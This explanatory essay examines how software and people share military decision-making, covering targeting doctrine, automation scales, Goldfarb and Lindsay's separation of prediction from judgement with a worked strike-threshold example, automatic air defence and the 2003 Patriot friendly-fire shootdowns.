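# How algorithms and people share the work of military decisions

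## The steps of a military decision and where algorithms enter

Military decision-making is how commanders and their staffs decide what a force will do, from where to send spare parts to whom to attack. A decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers findings or recommendations, which a person may accept or reject. Such systems date from the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) by Wood, Robbins and colleagues, and the early ones relied on complex decision trees that engineers wrote by hand. Developers have since moved towards training the software to find statistical patterns in large amounts of data. The word "algorithm" covers both kinds.

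A decision to use force is usually a chain of smaller tasks done by different people, and software can take over some of them. Present systems pick out vehicles in drone video, merge reports from many sensors, rank possible targets and draft plans. People are still usually assumed to be the ultimate decision-makers on the use of force, as Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang note in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2024).

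### One vehicle, from sensor to assessment

Suppose enemy missiles have been hitting an airfield, and a drone films a long vehicle under some trees a few hundred metres from a village. The vehicle might be a missile launcher or a timber lorry.

Armed forces decide on and carry out strikes through a targeting cycle, which runs from finding and identifying a possible target to approving a strike, carrying it out and assessing the result. American doctrine divides the cycle into six phases. A course guide from the Joint Chiefs of Staff lists them in order: the commander's objectives, target development and prioritisation, capabilities analysis (which weapon or other means would work), the commander's decision, mission planning and execution, and assessment.

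How much of this happens in advance depends on how much time the staff has. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* separates deliberate targeting, where planners have time to put a target into a plan or into the order that assigns aircraft their missions, from dynamic targeting, where the target turns up too late for that. It warns against equating dynamic targeting with moving targets, since planners can handle most mobile targets deliberately. If the vehicle may drive off within the hour, the staff will work through the short dynamic version: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess.

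The commander's part starts before the drone takes off. She has set the objective of stopping the attacks on the airfield, which makes a launcher worth looking for. The U.S. Air Force stresses that a potential target is important only to the extent that it enables enemy capabilities that the force must affect. Her superiors have issued rules of engagement, which limit when and how the force may attack, and a no-strike list of protected places and people.

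An image analyst next has to decide what the vehicle is and exactly where it stands. In a formal reservation to NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016), Italy placed positive identification, the confirmation that an object is what the force takes it for, in the fix step of dynamic targeting. The analyst can see the vehicle's length, its eight axles and the shape of its load, but she must infer the rest, including whether there is a working missile under the tarpaulin. Air Force doctrine distinguishes a target's physical characteristics from its functional ones (what it does, how active it is, whether it works at all), and warns that people usually cannot observe the functional ones directly and may have to speculate.

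This work is slow and tiring. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) ran a pilot with four image analysts of the Brazilian Air Force, whose job includes matching features in a picture, such as the diameter of a radar reflector, against the criteria in a technical manual. The analysts wrote a reconnaissance report on one image without AI and rated the mental demand at 6 out of 7. They also took a ten-question open-book test on the manual, which took them 26.5 minutes on average. A language model with access to the same manual equalled their score of 8 out of 10 in 7.1 minutes. With only four participants, the pilot is a feasibility check. The test questions covered antennas and electromagnetic waves, so the result shows that the model could look things up quickly, but not that it could identify a target in a photograph.

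A targeting officer (Americans say "targeteer") then turns the finding into a proposal. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* requires a basic file on each target that covers its identification, location, function, significance and description. In deliberate targeting, the entry first goes onto a list of candidates. It must be validated before it moves to the lists from which staffs nominate targets for attack. The officer also works out which weapon would be effective, and the staff prepare a collateral damage estimate, an approximation of the unintended deaths and destruction that the strike might cause. The village and the choice of a smaller bomb both affect this estimate.

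The legal adviser considers whether the force may attack at all. In military usage, a "target" is only something under consideration, and NATO says the term does not mean that a force can lawfully engage it. Before any engagement, a legal assessment must cover military necessity, distinction (whether the object is military or civilian), proportionality (whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage) and precautions in attack. The adviser gives an opinion on these points, and the commander decides.

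The person who decides on the strike may not be the commander who set the objective. NATO's principle is to delegate control of targeting to the lowest level reasonably possible, while American rules refer "sensitive" targets to a higher level, for instance when the likely harm to civilians exceeds a threshold set nationally. Whoever holds the authority weighs the threat to the airfield against the danger to the village and the chance that the analyst is wrong, then approves the strike, refuses it or asks for another look. If they approve it, an aircrew or a drone operator releases the weapon. Analysts then study new images to assess what the strike did, and if the missiles keep coming, the staff plan again.

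The steps in this chain involve both prediction and judgement. Prediction means using data to fill in missing information, such as the probability that the vehicle is a missile launcher. Judgement means deciding which aims to pursue and how to weigh the possible outcomes of an action, including errors. If the vehicle is 80 per cent likely to be a launcher, deciding whether that is high enough to act on, with a village nearby and an airfield under fire, still takes judgement, because the analyst's camera footage cannot settle the question.

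### Supporting a decision and applying force

Software can enter this chain at almost any step, but public debate has mostly concerned the final ones. Nadibaidze and colleagues use the International Committee of the Red Cross's definition of an autonomous weapon system, which is one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after someone has activated it. A decision-support system produces a marked image, a ranked list or a draft plan, and no force is applied until a person acts on that output.

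Whether a program counts as decision support or as part of an autonomous weapon depends on how a force uses its output as much as on the software itself. A program that recognises launchers in video is decision support when it draws a box on an analyst's screen. The same program becomes part of an autonomous weapon if it is installed in a missile and chooses what to hit. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) excludes AI used for physical control, such as guiding a missile in the last seconds of its flight or steering a drone swarm, and covers only cases where a human uses an AI system to make a decision.

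Within those limits they still find a wide range of tasks, which they sort into situational awareness (mapping friendly and enemy forces), planning and execution (pairing weapons with targets, generating courses of action) and prediction. They use "prediction" more narrowly than the sense above, to mean forecasting, such as giving early warning of a war or estimating the odds that a plan succeeds. In the wider sense, identifying a vehicle that is there now is also prediction.

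The word "support" is also loaded. Nadibaidze and colleagues use the standard term but caution that it assumes this kind of software always helps the person using it. Sometimes it appears to hinder them. Whether a given system helps is an empirical question.

### Levels and stages of automation

Engineers began sorting out these arrangements long before the present systems existed, and they started under water. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and their report is the origin of a ten-step scale of automation that researchers still use. In its later and best-known wording the steps run roughly as follows:

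1. The computer offers no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of possible actions.
3. It narrows the set down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for that.
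10. It selects and acts with no regard to the person.

The scale is useful but has only one dimension, and it mostly concerns choosing an action and carrying it out. It barely covers who collected the information or who interpreted it. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than anyone had expected.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and acting on it. Each stage can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, so describing a system takes four settings instead of one. Most later work builds on this refinement. The four stages resemble the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop of the American colonel John Boyd. Wood and colleagues place decision-support systems on that loop,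 where they help mainly with observing and orienting, and can then generate and rank options for the "decide" step.

The vehicle shows why four settings are better than one. The table gives three imagined ways of dealing with it.

| Stage | Headquarters with recognition software | Drone team with a self-guiding missile | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High: software steers the drone's camera over the search area | Low: an operator points the camera | High: the weapon's own sensor scans the area |
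| Analysing it | High: software marks the vehicle and gives a probability that it is a launcher | Manual: an analyst studies the video by eye | High: software classifies the vehicle |
| Selecting a decision | Manual: the commander decides, with legal advice | Manual: the commander decides, with legal advice | High: software selects the target, within an area and a target type that people set |
| Acting | Low: a crew flies to the vehicle and aims the weapon | High: after release the missile steers itself to the vehicle | High: the weapon attacks |

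The first two arrangements would go wrong in quite different ways, even though a single scale would place both somewhere in the middle. In the headquarters, a recognition error appears to the commander as a box and a number. In the drone team, the software doesn't identify anything, so the only error it can make is to miss the target.

Real products are often harder to assign to a single stage, since one product may cover several. Probasco and colleagues describe early demonstrations of language-model software that they liken to an all-purpose "battle buddy". Through one chat window, it identified enemy units, analysed intelligence, generated courses of action and sent commands to an uncrewed vehicle. A buyer would need to ask for the level of automation at each stage.

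Parasuraman and colleagues write that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". An analyst who used to watch video, for example, now checks alerts, which calls for different skills.

### In the loop and on the loop

Two phrases from this engineering tradition are now used in politics. With a human in the loop (step 5 of the old scale), the machine acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop (step 6), it acts unless a person stops it. In practice, if the person does nothing because she is busy or asleep, or because the radio link has failed, the weapon strikes the vehicle only in the second case.

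"In the loop" and "on the loop" each describe a person's role in one step, though speakers often apply them to a whole system. In the headquarters in the table, a person might be on the loop for the camera, which follows its own search pattern unless somebody redirects it, and in the loop for the release of a weapon. Being in the loop also doesn't imply any particular level of knowledge. A commander who approves a step is in the loop whether she has seen the video or only a line on a list.

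### Three ways of dividing the work

Stages and levels describe a system piece by piece. For the overall relation between person and machine, three broad models are useful.

In the replacement model, the machine does a whole task that a person used to do, within limits people set beforehand. For example, software might watch all the drone video and pass on only the vehicles it classifies as launchers, while nobody looks at the rest of the video.

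In the tool model, the machine supplies analysis on request or through an alert, and a person makes each decision. The analyst might have software measure the vehicle and compare it with known launchers, then decide for herself what to report.

In the partnership model, also called human-machine teaming, a person and a machine work on the same task, both take initiative, and the way they divide the work can change as they go. An officer planning the strike might sketch a route, and the machine might suggest, without being asked, an alternative that avoids a newly found radar. The officer might then give the machine the fuel calculations and set the timing himself.

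The undersea engineers made a related distinction between "trading" control, when an operator hands a task completely to the computer, and "sharing" it, when both work on the task at the same time. A headquarters may well do both in the same hour, so the models fit particular tasks better than whole organisations.

### The trouble with "AI"

All the software in these examples is marketed as AI. Wood and colleagues object to this and want the term used as little as possible in debate. Their loose list of military AI includes intelligence processing, target recommendation, autonomous weapons, swarms, logistics, the development of new tactics and office work. They argue that a criticism of one kind of system does not always apply to another.

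A rule-based program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed always gives the same answer for the same inputs, and an engineer can check the formula. An image classifier has no such formula, and it may fail on landscapes unlike those in its training data. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model that learned to spot flooded buildings in Houston but might not be able to do so in Germany or Russia. Training the classifier on more pictures of German villages might help with this problem, but it wouldn't help with a language model that drafts a target report, which can include a plausible detail that appears in none of its sources.

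Wood and colleagues concede that naming the system exactly only partly resolves a debate, because the context and limits of use usually matter more than the system itself in deciding whether a use is permissible. A launcher detector that makes one mistake in ten may be a great help in choosing which hour of video an analyst should watch first, but few commanders would let it release a weapon.

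## Separating prediction from judgement

Engineers can test how often a launcher detector makes mistakes, but how much each mistake matters is a question of judgement. This distinction is the basis of a theory of military AI by Avi Goldfarb, who studies the economics of AI at the University of Toronto, and Jon Lindsay, an international relations scholar at the Georgia Institute of Technology and a former U.S. Navy intelligence officer. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue that machine learning lowers the cost of prediction and so raises the value of the good data and clear judgement that prediction depends on. They conclude that an army's people matter more as it relies more on AI.

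### Four parts of a decision

On this account a decision needs data, prediction, judgement and action. In the example of the vehicle under the trees, the drone's video is the data and releasing the weapon is the action, which produces new images for the next decision. Goldfarb and Lindsay use an everyday example to separate prediction from judgement in *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, published in The National Interest. Software can estimate the chance of rain, but a person has to decide whether the risk of getting wet justifies the bother of carrying an umbrella.

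The list closely resembles the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues, but their third stage is selecting a decision, whereas Goldfarb and Lindsay's is assigning values to the possible outcomes. Once someone has assigned those values, a computer can select the decision by arithmetic.

The claim about value comes from the economics of complements, goods that people use together. When bread gets cheaper, people want more butter. Cheap cars made work for road builders and mechanics. In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, an earlier essay that uses the same model, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) find the same pattern in military history. Armies once made up for inaccurate weapons with volume of fire, in musket volleys and later in area bombing. Guided weapons let a smaller force do the same job, but somebody had to find each target and coordinate each attack, so command became more complex and headquarters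 grew.

Unlike butter, a judgement can sometimes be reused, as Goldfarb and Lindsay acknowledge. If people can state in advance exactly which situations call for which action, a machine can apply that one judgement to thousands of cases, and decision-making moves to the top of the organisation. If the situations vary too much, each prediction needs a fresh judgement from whoever is on the spot, and decision-making spreads downwards. They compare this to medicine, where some diagnoses lead straight to a treatment, while others, such as diabetes, require the doctor to fit the treatment to the patient. They therefore think full automation is possible, but they expect few chances for it in war, because the data are usually unreliable and the judgements hard.

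### When to strike

A derivation shows how prediction and judgement combine. Suppose the commander can only strike the vehicle or hold fire, and let p be the probability that the vehicle is a launcher. Compared with holding fire, striking a launcher brings a benefit B, and striking a harmless vehicle does harm C.

| | It is a launcher (probability p) | It is harmless (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
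| Strike | +B | −C |
| Hold fire | 0 | 0 |

Holding fire is scored as zero even though a launcher left alone will go on hitting the airfield, because B includes the damage that a strike would prevent. If striking a real launcher would also kill villagers, that harm is subtracted from B.

The expected gain from a strike is the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

pB − (1 − p)C

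Striking beats holding fire when this is above zero, which means when pB is greater than (1 − p)C. Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, and dividing by B + C gives the rule:

strike only if p > C/(B + C)

If B is 1 and C is 9, hitting a timber lorry is nine times as bad as hitting a launcher is good, and the threshold is 9/10, or 0.90. If C is 99, the threshold is 99/100, or 0.99. Suppose that in both cases the same classifier, given the same video of the same vehicle, reports a 0.95 probability that it is a launcher. With C at 9, a strike has an expected gain of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.50, so the commander should strike. With C at 99, the expected gain is 0.95 − 0.05 × 99 = −4.00, so she should hold fire.

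The rule is easier to use as odds: strike only if p/(1 − p) is greater than C/B. A probability of 0.95 is odds of 19 to 1, and the 80 per cent from the earlier example is 4 to 1. A commander who strikes at 80 per cent therefore implicitly judges that hitting a lorry by mistake is less than four times as bad as hitting a launcher is good.

Better video might raise p from 0.80 to 0.95. Other facts, such as how many missiles a launcher carries or how many people live in the village, can inform B and C, but the data do not determine the ratio between them.

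Better prediction can make judgement more valuable. With a blurred picture and a p of 0.50, the commander holds fire whether C is 9 or 99, so being vague about C does no harm. At 0.95, she strikes if C is 9 and holds fire if it is 99. If she acts as though C were 9 when on reflection she would have said 99, she orders a strike with an expected value of −4. At 0.999, she strikes under either ratio, so the exact ratio stops mattering again. Near-perfect prediction would take away much of the need to judge C precisely, but it would leave her the larger judgements, such as whether to hunt launchers at all.

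In practice she can often ask for another look. Suppose a second drone could show for certain whether the target is a launcher. The force would then strike only real launchers, with an expected value of 0.95. With C at 9, striking now is worth 0.50, so the look is worthwhile if the delay reduces the expected value by less than 0.45. With C at 99, she would otherwise hold fire, which is worth 0, so the same look is worth up to 0.95. How much delay to accept for a better prediction therefore depends on the judgement too.

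Some limits fall outside this calculation. The no-strike list rules out striking a vehicle on it whatever the value of p, so listing a vehicle is different from giving it an unusually high C. Goldfarb and Lindsay count setting objectives and such limits as the fullest case of judgement.

The rule also assumes that about 95 in every 100 vehicles with a score of 0.95 are launchers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that a targeting algorithm trained in one environment will produce confident but wrong outputs in another, and that operators cannot reliably spot these failures as they happen. If only 80 in 100 of those vehicles were launchers in a new country, a strike with C at 9 would have an expected value of 0.80 − 0.20 × 9 = −1.00, and a commander who trusted the score would make things worse. *Prediction Machines*, a set of U.S. Air Force Academy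 course notes, teaches cadets that high confidence in a wrong answer is perhaps the biggest weakness of such software.

An experienced officer's estimate of p needs checking against outcomes as much as a classifier's does. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of some 2,000 national security officials, found their intuitions "overwhelmingly overconfident".

### Which tasks suit a machine

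Bad data or unclear judgement can make a decision fail, so Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military tasks by how good the data is and how clear the judgement is. The table below uses the four labels from their 2020 essay but gives one concrete task for each, because the essay's own examples are broad (logistics and administration, targeting error, intelligence and planning, strategy and command).

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
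|---|---|---|
| Clear judgement | Automation advantage: reordering spare parts for lorries | Automation risk: picking out launchers in a country the force has hardly ever filmed |
| Difficult judgement | Human-machine teaming: searching a mass of intercepted messages for signs of what the enemy intends | Human advantage: deciding whether to open a second front |

Reordering parts is the easy case for automation because the army has years of records and knows what it wants. In Georgia Tech's 2022 account of the research, the civilian counterpart is the mining company Rio Tinto. Its self-driving trucks have good maps and predictable traffic, and they need people mainly when a road closes or something is in the way. In the same account, Lindsay said that people excited or frightened by killer robots should be looking at personnel systems, administration, logistics and repairs.

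The most dangerous cell is automation risk. A clear goal makes automation attractive but does not reveal that the data are thin. The commander may have settled B and C carefully and still kill the wrong people because p is wrong. Goldfarb and Lindsay's example is an autonomous weapon that fires on civilians or on its own side.

Their "human-machine teaming" is broader than the partnership model. It covers any decision support that people have to guide and audit, including an analyst querying a database of intercepts, even if the software never acts unprompted. Most of what they put in this cell would fall under the tool model.

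Lindsay's later article *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) explains in more detail why machine learning is hard to use in war. He argues that war complicates all eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell listed as favourable to automation. One is tolerance for error. Commanders accept a good deal of error in ordinary fighting and much less in a hostage rescue or anything nuclear, so the ratio of C to B changes from one mission to the next. Another is that whatever the software has learned should not change quickly. If AI speeds up war, as many people expect, it will weaken this condition, which it depends on.

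The grid helps in deciding what to ask about a task, but a task can move between cells. A launcher detector may move from the right-hand column to the left as the force collects more video during a war. Taddeo, Kot and Burling Nebe argue that defence ministries can and should use battlefield data to develop their AI. Their argument supports the claim that data are gaining value. It also means that a shortage of data in the first month of a war is a poor reason to assume one in the third year. The enemy has good reason to try to move tasks back to the right-hand column.

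### Bigger staffs and new targets

Goldfarb and Lindsay make two predictions about how AI will change war. The first is that armies that adopt it will become more complex. Somebody has to collect and clean the data, keep the systems running and decide what to do with a growing number of predictions. They expect junior people to do much of this work. In 1999 the American general Charles Krulak described a "strategic corporal", whose small decisions on the spot can have political consequences. In their 2020 essay, this corporal must also be "a talented hacker", able to tell whether the data behind a prediction are any good and to reprogram the system when they are not. As more people get a say in a decision, more of them can block or second-guess it, and it becomes harder to hold any one of them responsible.

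Their other prediction is that enemies will go after data and judgement. In the formula, an attack on the data corrupts p. The enemy might poison the training pictures or adopt a tactic that the classifier has never seen. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* also warns that compromised or outdated data can lead to a strike on the wrong target even where a person remains formally in control. A similar worry arose in the 1980s, when the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on the Reagan administration's missile defence programme. As Lindsay recounts, one of Parnas's objections was that the software had to rest on assumptions about enemy weapons, and the enemy could change some of them on the day of battle.

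An attack on judgement targets B and C instead. An enemy who parks launchers beside a school makes every mistake more harmful and starts an argument in the attacking country about whether such strikes are acceptable. Disinformation and efforts to split an alliance have similar effects. For these reasons, Goldfarb and Lindsay expect wars with AI to be long and inconclusive, while other writers expect them to be fast.

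In Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (March 2026), Lindsay applies the argument to the American attack on Iran. He discusses a Washington Post report that AI helped U.S. forces strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Palantir's Maven Smart System identifies potential targets from satellite and other intelligence, and Anthropic's language model, Claude, helps planners sort the information and decide on targets and priorities. Lindsay classes Claude as decision support rather than a weapon. He says the United States can use AI in war only because of decades of investment and experience, and that digital systems are "only as good as the organizations that use them".

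This fits the theory but doesn't test it much, since almost any fast campaign by a rich and experienced force would fit. A pace of a thousand targets in a day does not fit well with one of the earlier forecasts. In The National Interest, Goldfarb and Lindsay had expected complexity to bring "more delays and confusion" instead of faster and more decisive operations. But a count of targets doesn't show whether the strikes were decisive, or whether they took more staff or fewer. If a force kept up that pace for months with a much smaller headquarters, that would be real evidence against the forecast.

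The war in Ukraine is a harder case for the theory. Lindsay notes that some drones there use AI to acquire their targets because jamming prevents an operator from controlling them. The enemy attacked the link to human judgement, much as the theory predicts, but the response was to do without an operator at that point. People still decide beforehand what the drones may attack. They cannot make a fresh judgement when the target appears, so in this instance the pressure of war has favoured substituting a machine for a person.

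### Values inside the software

Prediction and judgement are not entirely separate, because people make value choices before the software produces any number. The people who label the training pictures must decide whether "launcher" includes a launcher with a broken engine, or a hired civilian lorry with a missile in the back. Engineers decide how heavily to penalise a missed launcher compared with a false alarm during training. Somebody also picks the score above which the software alerts the analyst.

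Suppose the software hides every vehicle that scores below 0.90. That would be the right cut-off for striking if C were nine times B. A commander who puts C at four times B would want to strike anything above 0.80, but she will never see the vehicle that scored 0.85. Even for a commander who puts C at nine times B, the cut-off is too high for alerts, since a false alert takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time and a missed one may lead to the loss of an aircraft. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) calls a version of this problem the "triage trap", in which the workflow narrows a commander's options before she knows that anyone has made a choice. It distinguishes this from ordinary automation bias, in which she sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software ranks highest.

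Goldfarb and Lindsay can accept nearly all of this, because they already count deciding which data to collect and which predictions to make as human tasks. But given this objection, the slogan that machines predict and people judge is wrong if "people" means the commander. A contractor's engineer may have made the judgement two years earlier, thinking of it as a technical setting.

The distinction still holds, because scores and thresholds have to be checked differently. Once people have agreed on what counts as a launcher, an engineer can check a score of 0.95 by counting how many vehicles with that score turned out to be launchers. Counting can't show that 0.90 is the right threshold unless someone also judges how serious the errors are. An obvious remedy for thresholds is to display the scores and have the command set the threshold under its own name. Labels are harder to change, since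 a new definition may require relabelling the pictures and retraining the classifier.

### Learning preferences from past decisions

If judgement can be reduced to a ratio, perhaps software can learn it. Suppose a commander has approved every strike at 0.95 or above and refused every one at 0.90 or below. By the odds version of the rule, her ratio of C to B is between 9 and 19. A program could work that out from the records and apply it to the next case. Judgement would then be one more thing to predict from data.

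A program can copy human judgement in routine work. For example, a supply office that has reordered tyres for ten years has shown how it weighs the cost of storage against the risk of running out, and a program can learn to do the same. Lindsay does not rule out automating judgement beyond routine work. In the 2022 Georgia Tech piece, he asked when judgement itself would be automated and whether some components of it cannot be.

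For strikes the inference is much shakier. An approval depends on what the commander believed as well as what she valued, and the record contains only her decision. If she approved a strike when the software gave a probability of 0.80, she may have thought a wrong strike was less than four times as bad as a right one was good. Or she may have felt 95 per cent sure, because of something a pilot told her or because officials tend to be overconfident, in which case she could have thought a wrong strike was up to 19 times as bad as a right one was good. A program that treats its own estimate as hers will underestimate how much she cares about lorry drivers and recommend strikes that she would refuse if she knew the real odds.

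The goals of a war also change; Lindsay describes them as ambiguous, contested and evolving. If the two governments open ceasefire talks tonight, a mistaken strike tomorrow may do far more harm than any mistake in the records, and the program has no past decision from which to learn this. An officer could tell the program about the talks, but she would then be supplying the judgement herself.

A perfect prediction of what a commander would choose does not show that she should choose it. If the program is trained on a year of her careless decisions, it will reproduce that carelessness. People who want a program to copy their past decisions first have to decide that those decisions were good.

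### When software writes the recommendation

James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, doubts that armies can keep prediction separate from judgement. In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), he agrees with Goldfarb and Lindsay that AI makes people more important in command, but he does not trust it even to help them assess the strategic situation. In a summary for CSIS, a think tank, he says that the division will blur into a continuum. Armies could in principle put barriers between the machine's analysis and the human decision, for instance through training and wargames, but he expects cognitive bias, politicised intelligence, bureaucratic inertia, poor relations between civilian and military leaders, and the race to be first to weaken them.

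Those reasons would apply to almost any decision aid. Language models add another, which Johnson does not discuss. A classifier gives a number, which the commander can see is not yet a decision. A language model can write in one paragraph that the vehicle is probably a launcher, the threat to the airfield is serious, the risk to the village is acceptable, and the force should strike. Nothing in the prose marks the change from prediction ("probably a launcher") to judgement ("acceptable").

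Lindsay replied in 2023 that generative AI also relies on statistical prediction, so judgement remains a human task. This is a fair description of how the software works but a weak reply to the objection. Text produced by prediction can still serve as a judgement when a commander receives it, and a model can rank outcomes and assign payoffs to them if asked. The 2020 essay's claim that machines don't understand why their predictions matter does not help much either. A current language model can competently list reasons why a launcher matters, and researchers have since tested such models on legal and escalation decisions.

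A better reply is that somebody must have the authority to set B and C, and a model doesn't gain that authority by producing fluent text. If the "probably" in the paragraph's advice to strike means 0.95, the rule makes the advice sound only if a wrong strike is less than 19 times as bad as a right one is good. An officer can ask who decided that it is. The commander may have given the ratio in her orders, in which case the software has only applied it. If nobody gave one, the model has used whatever weighting its training and the wording of the request happened to produce, and the commander still has to make the judgement that the paragraph appears to contain. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a monograph for the U.S. Army, proposes measures for checking, among other things, whether a system supports sound reasoning under uncertainty. This would be easier to check if a recommendation gave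 its probability and its assumed ratio on separate lines.

This answers the claim that the distinction has lost its meaning, but it is a weaker answer to Johnson's own worry about how people behave. He cites studies in which people deferred to machines more readily as a situation became more demanding, stressful and short of time. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* raises the same concern, that systems which reduce mental effort also encourage people to hand over judgement they should have kept. An officer with forty recommendations to read before dawn may know that "acceptable" is a value judgement and still not ask whose judgement it is.

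## Replacement: giving a whole task to the machine

One old argument for giving a whole task to a machine is that officers have too much to read. In 1951 a group of psychologists led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University proposed a way to choose which tasks to automate. Their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, compared people with the machines of the day. Engineers still call this comparison the Fitts list.

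| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Noticing very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
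| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Judgement | |

To use the list, a designer breaks a job into functions and assigns each one to whichever does it better, a person or a machine. In air defence, the designer would have a machine measure an aircraft's speed and compare it with a limit, and have a person work out why an airliner has left its route.

Several entries in the Fitts list are out of date. Electronic sensors now pick up signals that people can't see or hear, classifiers recognise many patterns, and databases store more than any person can remember. The method still works, because a designer can redo the comparison, but the machine tends to do better on more entries each time. Nehemiah Jordan objected in 1963, in *Allocation of Functions Between Man and Machines in Automated Systems*, that the comparison favours machines. Once engineers can describe a human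 function precisely enough to compare it with a machine's, they can usually build a machine that does it better. He thought designers should ask how people and machines complement each other. De Winter and Dodou (2014), in *Why the Fitts List Has Persisted Throughout the History of Function Allocation*, defend the list as a simple and general first approximation, which is probably the fairest way to treat it.

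### When a person is too slow

Missile defence is the clearest case for replacement because it can leave only seconds to act. A ship's radar 20 metres above the sea cannot detect a missile flying at 5 metres until it comes over the horizon, about 28 kilometres away. Suppose the missile travels at 1 kilometre per second, and the crew wants to hit it 10 kilometres out with an interceptor that averages the same speed. The interceptor needs 10 seconds to get there, so it must leave the ship when the missile is still 20 kilometres away. That leaves about 8 seconds after the missile crosses the horizon for a person or machine to detect it, identify it, choose a weapon and fire.

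If the missile flies at 0.3 kilometres per second, the same calculation gives 50 seconds. A trained officer could approve a launch in that time, but she would struggle with six missiles from different directions. The need for automation therefore depends on the attack, and a ship's commander may want a person to approve launches on one day and automatic fire on another.

Volume and fatigue are slower problems. Watching the footage from one drone that films round the clock takes three eight-hour shifts a day, so fifty drones require 150 shifts. People are also bad at watching for long periods. To find out why wartime radar operators missed submarines, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers look for an occasional double jump in a pointer moving round a dial. *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) reports that they missed noticeably more jumps after the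 first half-hour.

Sometimes the machine is better at the task. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 fighter from an aircraft carrier, the flight computer sets the angle of climb. According to Perry World House, pilots keep their hands off the stick because correcting the angle by hand makes a crash more likely. Under the Navy's manual, the pilot is to stay "out of the loop" but monitor the launch closely.

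### How automatic air defence works

An air-defence system works on tracks, a track being the record of one moving object that its radar follows. In automatic mode, the work runs roughly like this:

1. Officers mark out zones before the watch begins, for example a sector from which they expect an attack and a corridor for friendly aircraft.
2. They set identification criteria, such as speed, height, direction and whether the object answers "identification friend or foe" (IFF), a coded radio query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically.
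3. They write rules that link criteria to actions. One might order the system to engage anything in the eastern sector that flies low and fast towards the ship and gives no IFF reply.
4. The captain or another authorised officer decides whether to switch those rules on, and in which mode.
5. The radar detects an object, and the software builds a track and classifies it by the criteria.
6. If the track fits a rule, the software assigns a weapon and fires, unless an operator stops it.
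7. The radar checks whether the object is still coming, and the system may fire again.

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomous weapons policy, describes such an arrangement on the US Navy's Aegis ships in *Army of None* (2018). The ships carry prepared rules called "doctrine statements", which crews can combine with several levels of automation. The Washington Times (2024) contrasts Navy ships that can fire on anti-ship missiles and fast aircraft without a human order with Israel's Iron Dome, which predicts where a rocket will land but leaves a person to launch the interceptor.

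In automatic mode, people make the judgements in advance. Whoever wrote the rule about the eastern sector has already weighed the harm of hitting the wrong object against the benefit of stopping a missile, for every object that might turn up there. The captain adds a judgement about today's conditions when she switches the rule on. If an airliner with a broken transponder then strays into the sector, the ship can fire without anyone judging that particular case. A person can still veto the shot if there is time and something on the screen gives them a reason to.

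### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode an operator orders each launch, and in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed all three men aboard.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 to 23 March. The Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings in 2004. As the Tornado descended, its flight path matched the system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The system's operators saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They queried the track by IFF and got no answer, probably because the Tornado's IFF equipment had failed. They had about one minute to decide, and they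 fired in self-defence.

The board found that the criteria were too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the threat from Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. The crew's training taught them to react quickly and trust the system but gave them little practice in spotting false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

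On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The system had classified his aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to Scharre, an officer ordered the launchers switched from standby to ready but did not intend them to fire. The system was in automatic mode and had a track that met its criteria, so it fired.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and published a summary in 2005. It criticised the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, the poor links between air-defence units and a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks. In the war, however, Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

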